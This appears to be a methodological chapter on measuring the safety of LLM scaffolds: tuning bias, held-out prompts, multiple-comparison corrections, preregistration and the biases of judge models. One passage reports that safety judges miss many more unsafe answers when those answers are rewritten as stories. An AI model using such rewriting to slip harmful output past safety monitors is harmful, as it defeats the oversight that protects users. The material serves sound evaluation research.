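Running each system several times makes its unsafe rate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias from trying many versions of a scaffold and reporting the best one. In a critic-and-revise scaffold, a developer can adjust settings such as the critic's wording, the number of rounds and the rule for stopping early. Other methods have their own settings, such as the number of samples in best-of-N, the threshold in a filter or verifier, and the strength in steering. Five critic wordings, two choices for the number of rounds and two stopping rules make 20 versions. If the developer picks the version with the fewest unsafe answers on the test prompts, part of its score will be luck.

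### A gain from nothing

Suppose every version is useless, so each prompt gets an unsafe answer as often as it does without the scaffold. Each version then averages 20 unsafe answers in 100, with the run-to-run standard deviation of 2.4 points calculated earlier. On average, the lowest result among several versions falls below 20 by the standard deviation times a constant that depends on the number of versions.

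| Useless versions tried | Constant | Unsafe answers, best version | Apparent gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 17.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

If the developer runs the winner again, its expected result is 20, the same as the others. The constants apply to results that are independent and roughly normal. The bias is smaller if the versions' random errors are positively correlated, for example when the developer applies several filter thresholds to the same answers.

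van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves the general result. If each option's score is right on average, the highest score still overstates the best option's true value on average, unless the best option always comes out on top. The bias can be greatest when all the options are equally good, as in the table.

Fresh runs on the same prompts remove the effect of lucky answers, but a version may also score well because it happens to suit those prompts. Suppose each critic wording changes the probability of an unsafe answer on each of the 24 wavering prompts from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75, at random, and has no average effect across all prompts of this kind. The best of 20 wordings still looks 4.6 points safer in the first run. A quarter of the variance between wordings comes from how well they happen to suit these prompts, so the advantage shrinks to about 1.1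 points in fresh runs on the same 100 prompts and disappears on new ones.

Running each wording ten times before choosing doesn't solve this. The winner then looks only 2.6 points safer, but 2.0 of those points will show up in every later test on the same prompts, even though that gain doesn't exist on other prompts.

### How large the effect is in practice

Most of the measurements come from prompt optimisation on ordinary tasks, where a program can check the answers. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed selection set. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

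The results were worse when the model started from an instruction that was already good, which is probably closer to what a developer refining a safety scaffold would do. With 16 items and four seeds, the loops' reported gains averaged 12.5 points on classifying questions and 14.1 on sorting bank customers' queries, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points, respectively.

Other studies found smaller losses, at least on average. In 17 optimisation runs described in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the tuning data and 5.2 on test data, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. Individual runs can do much worse, and *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports one in which a 15.6-point gain during selection became a 3.2-point loss on the test.

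There is less evidence from safety defences. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a group of small neural networks that detect jailbreaks. Adjusting the detection threshold raised its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.77 to 0.92. The adjustment apparently used the same 50-item benchmark as the reported results. The paper warns that tuning a threshold on the final test set makes the estimate too optimistic, and without a second set of prompts nobody can tell how much of the 0.15 gain is real.

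### Development and held-out prompts

The basic remedy is to split the prompts into a development set and a held-out set before tuning begins. The developer tries versions on the development set, freezes the best one, and then runs it and the baseline on the held-out set. The main result comes only from the held-out set.

Related prompts have to go in the same set. If one wording of the shoplifting request is in the development set and four are in the held-out set, the developer has in effect tuned on all five. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used a strict version of this rule. The researchers tuned a research agent's prompt with a 24-task validation set, then tested it on 500 tasks from 254 topics, none of which the optimiser had seen. The score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. This gain was smaller than on the validation set but clearly significant.

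A very small development set also leads to bad choices. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that both scored 16 out of 24 on the development set but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out items. In *MAGE* (2026), a prompt that an optimiser had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0% on the test, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. That test had only 50 questions, but a 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

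The held-out set needs about 170 prompts to detect an 8-point gain with 80% power, so the 100 prompts of the invented test can't be used for both tuning and testing. If the developer has already tuned on them, it is best to keep them for development and collect new prompts for the test.

A held-out set becomes another development set if the developer looks at the result, changes the critic and tests again. After five such rounds, the best result has the same kind of bias as the best of five versions. Beyer and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers release fresh held-out prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter. They also want fixed, separate splits for training and evaluation, because a model trained to resist one dataset's prompts looks more robust when researchers test it on similar ones.

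Hu and Tang tried a small check that developers can run after tuning. They scored the original and final instructions on 64 items that the tuning loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the tuning budget, and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

They also tested whether stricter rules during tuning would help, such as accepting a rewrite only if it passed McNemar's test. None reliably beat keeping whichever version scored better. On question classification, requiring McNemar's test reduced the real improvement by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models they tried, because it rejected too many good rewrites. A developer can therefore use fairly loose rules on the development set, provided that the final test is strict.

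### Nested selection

When new prompts are too expensive, the developer can use nested cross-validation to tune and test on the old ones. The developer divides the 100 prompts into five groups of 20. For each group, they find the version with the fewest unsafe answers on the other 80 prompts and record how it did on the 20. This gives 100 results, each from a version chosen without using the prompt it is tested on. It needs no extra model calls if every version has already answered every prompt.

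The five rounds may choose different versions, so the result describes the tuning procedure more than any one scaffold. It also tends to be slightly pessimistic, since each choice uses fewer prompts and is more likely to miss the best version. For a safety claim, that is easier to accept than an optimistic error. In an example by Varma and Simon that van Hasselt cites, the true error was 50%, the estimate from the best setting's own score was 41.7%, and the nested cross-validation estimate was 54.2%.

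Nested selection corrects only for the choice among finished versions. If the developer read the scaffold's failures on all 100 prompts and rewrote the critic to fix them, every version already contains information from every group, so a fair test requires new prompts.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method for prompt search. The method freezes a shortlist of candidates, then splits a separate pool of questions in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them. On mathematics questions, with candidates from random search, the winner's score on the data used to choose it was 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. The winner's score also correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases.

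That comparison exaggerates the bias. The reference's weights barely depend on accuracy, and a candidate 20 points more accurate than another gets only 22% more weight. The reference is so close to the shortlist's average that part of the 3.1 points is the winner's real advantage. An ordinary held-out test came out 1.5 points above the same reference, so reusing the data probably accounts for about half of the gap. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the figures mix estimation error with differences between the rules.

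### Tune the baseline as hard as the method

Held-out prompts give an unbiased score for each system, but the comparison is still unfair if the developer spent far more time tuning the scaffold than the baseline. Trying more versions can find one that really is better. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) shows this for neural networks. When validation scores predict test scores well, a team that trains more models ends up with a best model that scores higher on the test set too. Two teams' best results are therefore comparable only if they made similar numbers of attempts.

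The same seems to hold for prompts. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared an optimiser that accepted every new prompt with one that checked new prompts on validation data. Validation helped significantly when the optimiser had five new prompts to choose from (p = 0.0014) but not when it had one (p = 0.44). At least in that set-up, most of the benefit came from having more chances to find a good prompt.

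In the invented test, suppose a short safety instruction reduces the baseline's unsafe answers from 20 to 15, but the developer tried only one wording of it and five wordings of the critic. The best of five equally good wordings of the baseline's instruction would have produced about 12 unsafe answers on the development prompts, the same as the scaffold. The developer should therefore give both systems the same number of attempts, or the same total computation if one needs much more computation per attempt.

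Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to show how much a result depends on tuning. Instead of reporting only the best score, researchers report the best score they would expect from one attempt, two attempts and so on. If the settings are independent random draws, the expected best of n attempts is

E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over the different scores v and P is the share of attempts that scored at or below v. The bracket is the probability that the best of n draws is exactly v, because the best is at most v only if all n draws are. For unsafe rates, where lower is better, the inequalities point the other way.

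Suppose the five critic wordings gave 12, 15, 16, 18 and 19 unsafe answers on the development prompts. One wording picked at random would give 16 on average. With two random picks, repeats allowed, the chance of getting the best wording at least once is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and the better result would average 14.6. These figures show readers that reaching 12 took some searching.

*Show Your Work* found comparisons in which the winner depended on the number of tuning attempts. In classifying film reviews, a simple logistic regression did better with fewer than ten attempts and a neural network did better with more. Yet only 10% of 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading language-processing conference, reported the number of attempts. The paper adds that if the less tuned of two systems wins, tuning it more would not have changed that conclusion, but if the more heavily tuned system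 wins, the cause could be the method, the tuning or both.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula makes the expected best look worse than it is, because it can draw the same attempt twice. Drawing without repetition removes this bias and, in the example, changes the expected best of five attempts from 13.1 to 12. The paper also found that 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by 20 attempts.

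Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the unbiased formula is noisier. In their simulations, the original formula had the smallest average squared error, and the unbiased one more often led to choosing the wrong model. Lourie, Cho and He (2023) showed in *Show Your Work with Confidence* that either formula can give contradictory results on different samples of 25 attempts, and derived confidence bands that hold for the whole curve at once.

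For a scaffold with five or ten versions, publishing every version's score matters more than the choice of formula. Whichever formula is used, the curve assumes random attempts, but developers usually write each critic after seeing how the last one failed. The curve also uses development scores, so it improves with more attempts even when all the versions are useless, and it can't replace a held-out test.

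### Several models, attacks and benchmarks

A developer who tests a single frozen scaffold on several models, attacks and benchmarks still gets many chances at a lucky result. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) mentions a study that tested 19 attacks against 9 defences, or 171 combinations in all. If none of the defences did anything, about eight or nine combinations would be significant at the 5% level by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

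The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's procedure is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values and, if there are five, compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of making any false claim at or below 5%, however the comparisons are related.

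The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of claims that are false. With five p-values and a target rate of 5%, it compares the smallest with 0.01, the next smallest with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts that result, and all those with smaller p-values, as significant. The procedure works for independent comparisons and for many positively related ones.

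Suppose the developer tests the scaffold on five benchmarks and gets these p-values, each from a one-sided test of whether the scaffold is safer:

| Benchmark | p | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
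| Claims allowed | 4 without correction | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Holm's procedure suits claims that a reader will act on. Controlling the false discovery rate is more useful for screening, for instance when a company wants to narrow 40 candidate defences to a few for closer study and can accept that some of those won't work.

The developer also has to decide which comparisons to correct together. Correcting within each setting and correcting across all settings can give very different counts of significant results, as they did in *Sample More, Reflect Less*. Both choices are defensible, so the developer should choose before seeing the results. A claim that the scaffold works on all five benchmarks needs no correction, because it already requires every p-value to be below 0.05.

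### On how many benchmarks does it work?

Papers often count significant results to estimate how many datasets show an improvement. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, simulated 100 datasets on which two systems were equally good. Counting significant results produced at least one false improvement in 96% of simulations. They recommend instead a lower bound on the number of datasets with a real improvement, which exceeds the true number at most 5% of the time.

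To test whether at least u of N datasets show an improvement, the method sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and checks whether the rest still contain evidence of an effect. The Bonferroni version multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by N − u + 1. For the five benchmarks, this gives 5 × 0.004 = 0.02 for u = 1, 4 × 0.011 = 0.044 for u = 2, and 3 × 0.020 = 0.06 for u = 3. Only the first two results are below 0.05, so the developer can claim an improvement on at least two benchmarks.

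The other version uses Fisher's method, which combines all the remaining p-values instead of using only the smallest. It gives p = 0.012 for three or more benchmarks and p = 0.07 for four or more, so the developer can claim a gain on at least three. But it doesn't identify which three, and the datasets have to be independent. When Dror and colleagues simulated related datasets, Fisher's version gave too high a count in 23% of cases.

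Safety benchmarks often aren't independent, because several reuse the same harmful requests. Different attacks on the same 50 requests aren't independent either. The Bonferroni version is safer in these cases, and Holm's procedure can then identify which benchmarks show gains.

When the datasets are independent, Fisher's version can find more improvements than the simple count. Dror and colleagues compared two programs for analysing sentence structure on seven kinds of text. One scored higher on all seven, but the difference was significant on only two. Using Fisher's version, they could conclude that it was really better on at least five, because seven modest results in the same direction together provide strong evidence.

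This works only if the p-values are one-sided. In another of their comparisons, on 23 languages, Holm's procedure picked out six, but in three of those the supposedly better system had the lower accuracy. A developer who used two-sided p-values could likewise count a benchmark where the scaffold did harm as a success.

### Does correction hide real effects?

Corrections reduce power, and safety tests have little to spare. At the 1% level, which Bonferroni's correction requires for five comparisons, the invented test's power to detect an 8-point gain falls from 49% to about 24%. Reaching 80% power takes roughly 250 prompts instead of the 170 needed at the 5% level. A developer who corrects for every comparison could discard a useful defence, which can also lead to harm.

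The usual solution is to label exploratory and confirmatory results separately. The developer names one or two main comparisons in advance and corrects for multiple comparisons only among those. The developer reports all other results as exploratory, with effect sizes and intervals but no claim of significance. An interesting exploratory result then becomes the main comparison in the next test, on new prompts. This loses little statistical power, but the developer has to admit that most of the results are tentative.

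Hu and Tang's study shows why the labels matter. In their exploratory runs, tuning on 16 items appeared to worsen the sorting of bank queries. With eight new seeds and new held-out items, the average loss was 0.6 points, well within the range expected from chance. If they had published after the first stage, readers might have taken the harm as established.

### What preregistration fixes

Preregistration means writing down the plan, with a date, before the confirmatory test. For the invented scaffold, the plan would name:

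- the frozen scaffold, the model version and the baseline, including how much tuning each received
- the held-out prompts, the number of runs and any reason for excluding an answer
- the judge and the main outcome, such as the unsafe rate after one attempt
- the statistical test, the main comparisons and the correction for them
- when data collection stops.

The last item matters because adding data until a result becomes significant is another way of getting many chances at a significant result. Hu and Tang planned four seeds for one part of their study and found no significant reduction in the gap between selection and held-out scores. They then added four more, and the combined p-values were 0.010 and 0.033. They labelled these p-values exploratory because they had decided to continue after seeing the first results and had chosen some details of the analysis even later.

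For the main part of the study, they wrote down the design and five hypotheses before the first run. They archived the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of 336 runs had finished, and listed their later departures from the plan. Several hypotheses failed, including the one that a calibrated acceptance rule would beat simple selection. Because they also reported these failures, readers can trust the successes more.

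Preregistration doesn't fix a poor judge or an unsuitable set of prompts. It is also easy to abuse in this field because a test may take only an hour, so a developer could run it privately, see a good result and then register the plan. A stronger safeguard is to have someone else keep the held-out prompts and run the frozen scaffold on them after the developer registers the plan.

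## Check whether the scoring treats both systems alike

A fresh test on held-out prompts still depends on the judge that labels the answers, and every judge makes mistakes. If the mistakes are equally common for both systems, they make a real gain look smaller. If the judge misses harmful answers more often when they come from the scaffold than from the undefended model, the scaffold can look safer even when it isn't.

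A critic-and-revise scaffold can lead to unequal scoring because it changes an answer's wording as well as its content. After revision, a guide to shoplifting may open with a warning and be framed as advice for shop owners, but still explain how to steal. A judge that relies on blunt wording to recognise harm would rate it as safe.

### How judge error changes the unsafe rate

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge labels unsafe. Specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe. Together with the true unsafe rate, they determine the rate that the test shows on average:

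observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The observed unsafe rate includes both the unsafe answers the judge catches and the safe ones it wrongly flags. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 20 of 100 answers are truly unsafe. It catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 safe ones, so the observed rate is 22%. The table compares this judge with one whose sensitivity falls to 0.60 on revised answers.

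| Case | True rates | Observed rates | Observed gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain, same judge error for both systems | 20% to 12% | 22% to 15.2% | 6.8 |
| No gain, judge misses more in revised answers | 20% to 20% | 22% to 16% | 6 |
| Real gain, judge misses more in revised answers | 20% to 12% | 22% to 11.6% | 10.4 |

In the second case, the judge misses 8 unsafe answers in the scaffold's output instead of 2, and the six extra misses look like fixes.

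When the judge's error rates are the same for both systems, the observed gain is the true gain multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.85. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The relative reduction also shrinks, from 40% to 31%.

False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If the true unsafe rate were 1%, this judge would flag 5.9% of answers as unsafe, and about 85% of those would be safe. Even if a scaffold removed every unsafe answer, the judge would still flag 5%.

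The judge's false alarms also add up over repeated attempts. If a system always answers safely and the judge has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt, ten attempts at a prompt produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to allow for the judge's false-alarm rate when they count a prompt as broken after any success.

### Correct the rates and widen the interval

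Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used for medical screening tests since the 1970s:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends using a language-model judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct for its scoring errors. Both are estimated from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labelled.

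In the invented test, the judge reported 20 and 12 unsafe answers. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95 for both systems, the corrected rates are 17.6% and 8.2%, a gain of 9.4 points. If its sensitivity is only 0.60 for revised answers, the scaffold's corrected rate rises to 12.7% and the gain falls to 4.9 points. The gain disappears if sensitivity for revised answers is about 0.45.

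The calibration set is itself a sample, so the confidence interval has to include its error. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m_safe + t² × se(1 − se)/m_unsafe] / (se + sp − 1)²

where o is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, n the number of test answers, and se and sp the sensitivity and specificity. The two m values are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers in the calibration set. For the actual interval, Lee and colleagues add one or two imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples.

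Suppose people label 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers for each system. The standard error of the undefended model's rate rises from 4.0 to 5.2 points, and it would still be 2.2 points with unlimited test prompts. The corrected gain of 9.4 points has a 95% interval of about −1 to 20 points, which includes zero, unlike the uncorrected paired interval.

Lee and colleagues also show how to use the labels more efficiently. The developer first labels a small pilot set, with perhaps ten answers of each kind, and then divides the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. For the undefended model, the best split of 200 labels would be about 154 safe answers and 46 unsafe ones, which would cut the calibration part of the variance by about a quarter. Finding the right mix takes some searching, because nobody knows which answers are truly unsafe until a person has read them.

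The correction makes sense for tests with thousands of answers. The invented test has only 200, fewer than the 400 labels this calibration would use, so the developer should label them all by hand instead of using the judge.

### One calibration for both systems can mislead

A developer could halve the labels needed by calibrating the judge once and using the result for both systems. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the calibration set has a different mix of safe and unsafe answers from the test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Sharing the calibration also makes the gain look more certain, because calibration errors largely cancel when the developer subtracts one rate from the other. The corrected gain in the invented test would then have an interval of about 1 to 18 points.

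But sharing a calibration works only if the judge treats both systems alike, which is what the developer needs to check. In the example with no true gain, calibrating on the undefended model's answers would turn the observed rates of 22% and 16% into 20% and 12.9%. The false gain would grow from 6 to 7.1 points because the correction divides the gain by J. If J were 0.3, the correction would more than triple the false gain.

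Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw labels from two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting those labels with one calibration shared by both models widened the gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Both corrected intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have confidently picked the less accurate model.

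The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident error, but the interval for that judge then ran from −63.5 to 52.8 points.

A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the share of unsafe answers that people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge:

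estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in whole test − judge's rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how good the judge is, and would be about 0.7 for the judge in the invented test. Suppose people find 13% of a sample of the scaffold's answers unsafe, while the judge flags 16% of that sample and 15% of the whole test. The estimate is then 13 + 0.7 × (15 − 16) = 12.3%. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

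Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two, with intervals. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out a shared calibration, but a shared calibration can still mislead when the difference is near zero. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero, and many reported safety gains are no larger than these gaps.

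### How much judges differ between systems

The two models in Fiedler's comparison came from different companies. A scaffold's answers come from the same model as the baseline's, so the judge might treat them more evenly. But judges can treat even closely related systems differently. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular safety judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, on 5,269,564 answers and compared the attack success rates. They found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models, even among four models all derived from Mistral 7B. This comparison shows how much the choice of judge matters, but not which judge was right.

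Style alone can have a large effect on a judge's verdicts. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 50 unsafe and 50 safe answers and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news or as a story. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the rewriting had barely changed how harmful the answers were. But HarmBench's judge missed 36% of the unsafe answers when they were written as stories, up from 12% before the rewriting.

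The table applies their error rates to a system whose true unsafe rate is 20% in both styles:

| Judge | Observed rate, original style | Observed rate, story style | False gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 35.2% | 24.0% | 11.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 18.0% | 9.2% | 8.8 |
| WildGuard | 29.2% | 22.4% | 6.8 |
| LLaMA Guard | 28.8% | 34.0% | −5.2 |

For two of the four judges, turning every answer into a story would produce a larger apparent gain than the invented scaffold does. These figures are rough because a single answer changes an error rate by 2 points. Most scaffolds also change the style less than turning every answer into a story would.

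A judge that is more accurate on one system's answers can also bias the comparison. HarmBench's judge was slightly more accurate on bullet points than on the original answers, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. This difference would lower the observed rate of harmful answers by 5.2 points even if safety did not change.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the output of real attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five kinds of attack on four open models, kept the answers that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful, and collected more than 6,000 human labels for them. They ran four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. When the harmful requests were undisguised, HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Moving the threshold between safe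 and unsafe didn't help much, because the judges' scores were hardly related to the human ratings.

The title overstates the problem for ordinary tests. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged, so they left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. For the same reason, their data can't show how much harm judges miss overall. They also tested no defences. But a safety comparison often depends on difficult answers like the ones they studied, because when both systems plainly refuse, that adds nothing to the gain.

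They also found that agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy. On several kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the people. Averaging several judges didn't solve the problem, probably because they share weaknesses.

Some judges also change their verdict when they see the same text twice, as Larsen's did. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a judge scored 10,870 answers twice and gave 98.3% of them the same label both times. At that rate, scoring 100 pairs of identical answers would produce about two spurious changes, split evenly on average between fixes and breaks. The developer can avoid them by scoring each distinct text only once. This matters when the developer compares the scaffold's final answers with its own drafts and the critic often leaves the draft unchanged.

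### A test of three scaffolds

Gringras's study is one of the largest tests of how scaffolds affect safety scores, and it shows several ways in which scoring can decide the result. It covers 60,112 scored answers from six leading models, as they stood in February 2026. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator
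- a critic scaffold, in which a second call checks the first answer for harm and errors and the model may revise it once
- a map-reduce scaffold, which splits the question into parts, has separate calls answer them and then combines the results.

The four benchmarks measure social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). These are milder properties than resistance to jailbreaks. Gringras registered the main plan in advance and set a 2-point margin for calling a scaffold equivalent to a direct answer.

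| Benchmark | Safe answers, direct | ReAct, change in points | Critic, change in points | Map-reduce, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Truthfulness | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusal | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Across all four benchmarks, ReAct and the critic were significantly worse than direct answers, but the differences were small enough to fall within the equivalence margin. Large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the average, and only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were equivalent on their own.

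The critic's 7.6-point loss on the bias test came from questions whose passage contained the answer. Accuracy on those fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on questions with no clear answer rose slightly. A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the review instructions caused the loss. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only those instructions. With mild instructions, no model's bias score moved by more than 4 points. With an aggressive instruction to look for bias, all six models did worse, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and they chose "unknown" more often even when the passage gave the answer. A control with neutral review instructions would expose this kind of effect.

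### A fall in safety that was partly a change in the question

Map-reduce lowered the overall score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), which is one more failure for every 14 questions. Part of the cause was that most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them up removed the answer options. In 150 recorded cases, 75 of the questions that entered the scaffold contained options. Among the calls that worked on the parts, options appeared in none of 150 first calls, 3 of 148 second calls and 5 of 125 third calls.

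Gringras then added the options to every call, using 200 bias and truthfulness questions for each of five models. Claude Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 through map-reduce, and it gave 186 through map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 40 to 91% of the loss in four of the models but none in Llama 4, so the missing options explain only part of the fall. A company that runs such a scaffold would still see the lower scores, but they overstate how much splitting a task makes the models less safe.

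The size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. The average change across models was close to zero. A developer who tested only one of these two models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Changing the question format had a similar effect, even when the model stayed the same. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. In open-ended form, safety scores were 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 9.2 points lower. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine changes in the models' behaviour with differences in scoring. Either way, both systems need the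 same question format and scoring method.

These results also make a single combined safety score hard to defend. Gringras estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably such a score would rank models if the scaffolds and benchmarks changed. The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anywhere from almost useless to quite reliable for ranking models.

The study has weaknesses. No person re-scored the answers, and Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the map-reduce effect fell to 5.6 points, and the small losses from ReAct and the critic were no longer significant.

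### Keyword scoring and answer-reading bugs

An earlier version of Gringras's paper used a program that recognised refusals by keywords. When Gringras replaced it with a language-model judge, four of five exploratory findings changed. For example, keyword scoring showed a 28.6-point collapse in exact three-way agreement, and the judge showed none. The share of intermediate calls that leaked information was 39.3% by keyword scoring and 4.4% by the judge. The fifth finding, a fall in over-refusal under map-reduce, was similar with both methods, at 15.3 points by keyword scoring and 13.7 by the judge.

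The keyword program did badly because scaffolds produce long reasoning, which it wrongly scored as partial compliance, so its error differed between the systems being compared. Such programs are tempting for safety tests because they take little compute. The three-sample refusal rule in the invented test also uses one, but a separate judge should still score its answers.

Simple bugs can be just as misleading. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, Gringras's program looked for a single capital letter as the model's answer. When a response began "I can determine that...", the program read the word "I" as the chosen option. One product encouraged long responses and another short ones, so the bug widened the gap between them from 15 points to 48. In another case, the software had left out the answer options, and the resulting score of 0% for choosing "unknown" looked like evidence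 of severe bias. Both results had plausible explanations, and Gringras found the errors only by reading the prompts and raw responses.

### Better formatting can pass for correction

Many scoring programs count an answer as wrong or unsafe if they can't parse it. A second pass often tidies the format, so it can raise the score without improving the content. Suppose the developer's program looks for a final answer after a set phrase, and it marks 20 of the undefended model's answers unsafe, 6 of them only because they lack that phrase. If the revision step adds the phrase, the scaffold gets credit for six fixes even though the content of those answers is the same.

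Gringras's data include a small example of this. On the multiple-choice questions, the program failed to read 1.7% of Llama 4's direct answers but only 0.1% of its answers through the ReAct scaffold. The scaffold appeared to improve safety by 3.0 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and by 2.0 points when Gringras left them out. About a third of the apparent gain may therefore have come from better formatting.

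Counting unreadable answers as unsafe can also make a method look worse than it is. Gemini 3 Pro gave unreadable answers 3.4% of the time with the ReAct scaffold, compared with 1.0% without it. The scaffold seemed to lower safety by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but to raise it by 0.6 points when they were excluded. Excluding them also reduced Opus 4.6's safety loss under map-reduce from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

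Leaving out unreadable answers can skew the comparison, because the prompts that cause them may be unusually hard. The developer should report the result with and without these answers and, when leaving one out, drop its prompt for both systems. A more direct control is to put the baseline's answers through a step that repairs only the format. If this removes most of the difference, the critic added little beyond fixing the format. For free-text answers, it is simpler to use a judge that doesn't require a set format.

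### Specification curves

A result may depend on choices that nobody can settle from the data, such as whether a partial refusal counts as safe. A specification curve repeats the analysis for every reasonable combination of these choices and shows the results in order of size. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on one convenient choice.

Gringras's main curve has 18 versions, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two treatments of unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18, cutting the odds of a safe answer by 27 to 49%. A wider, exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 versions, of which 256 include map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered safety in 249 of those 256, and significantly in 233.

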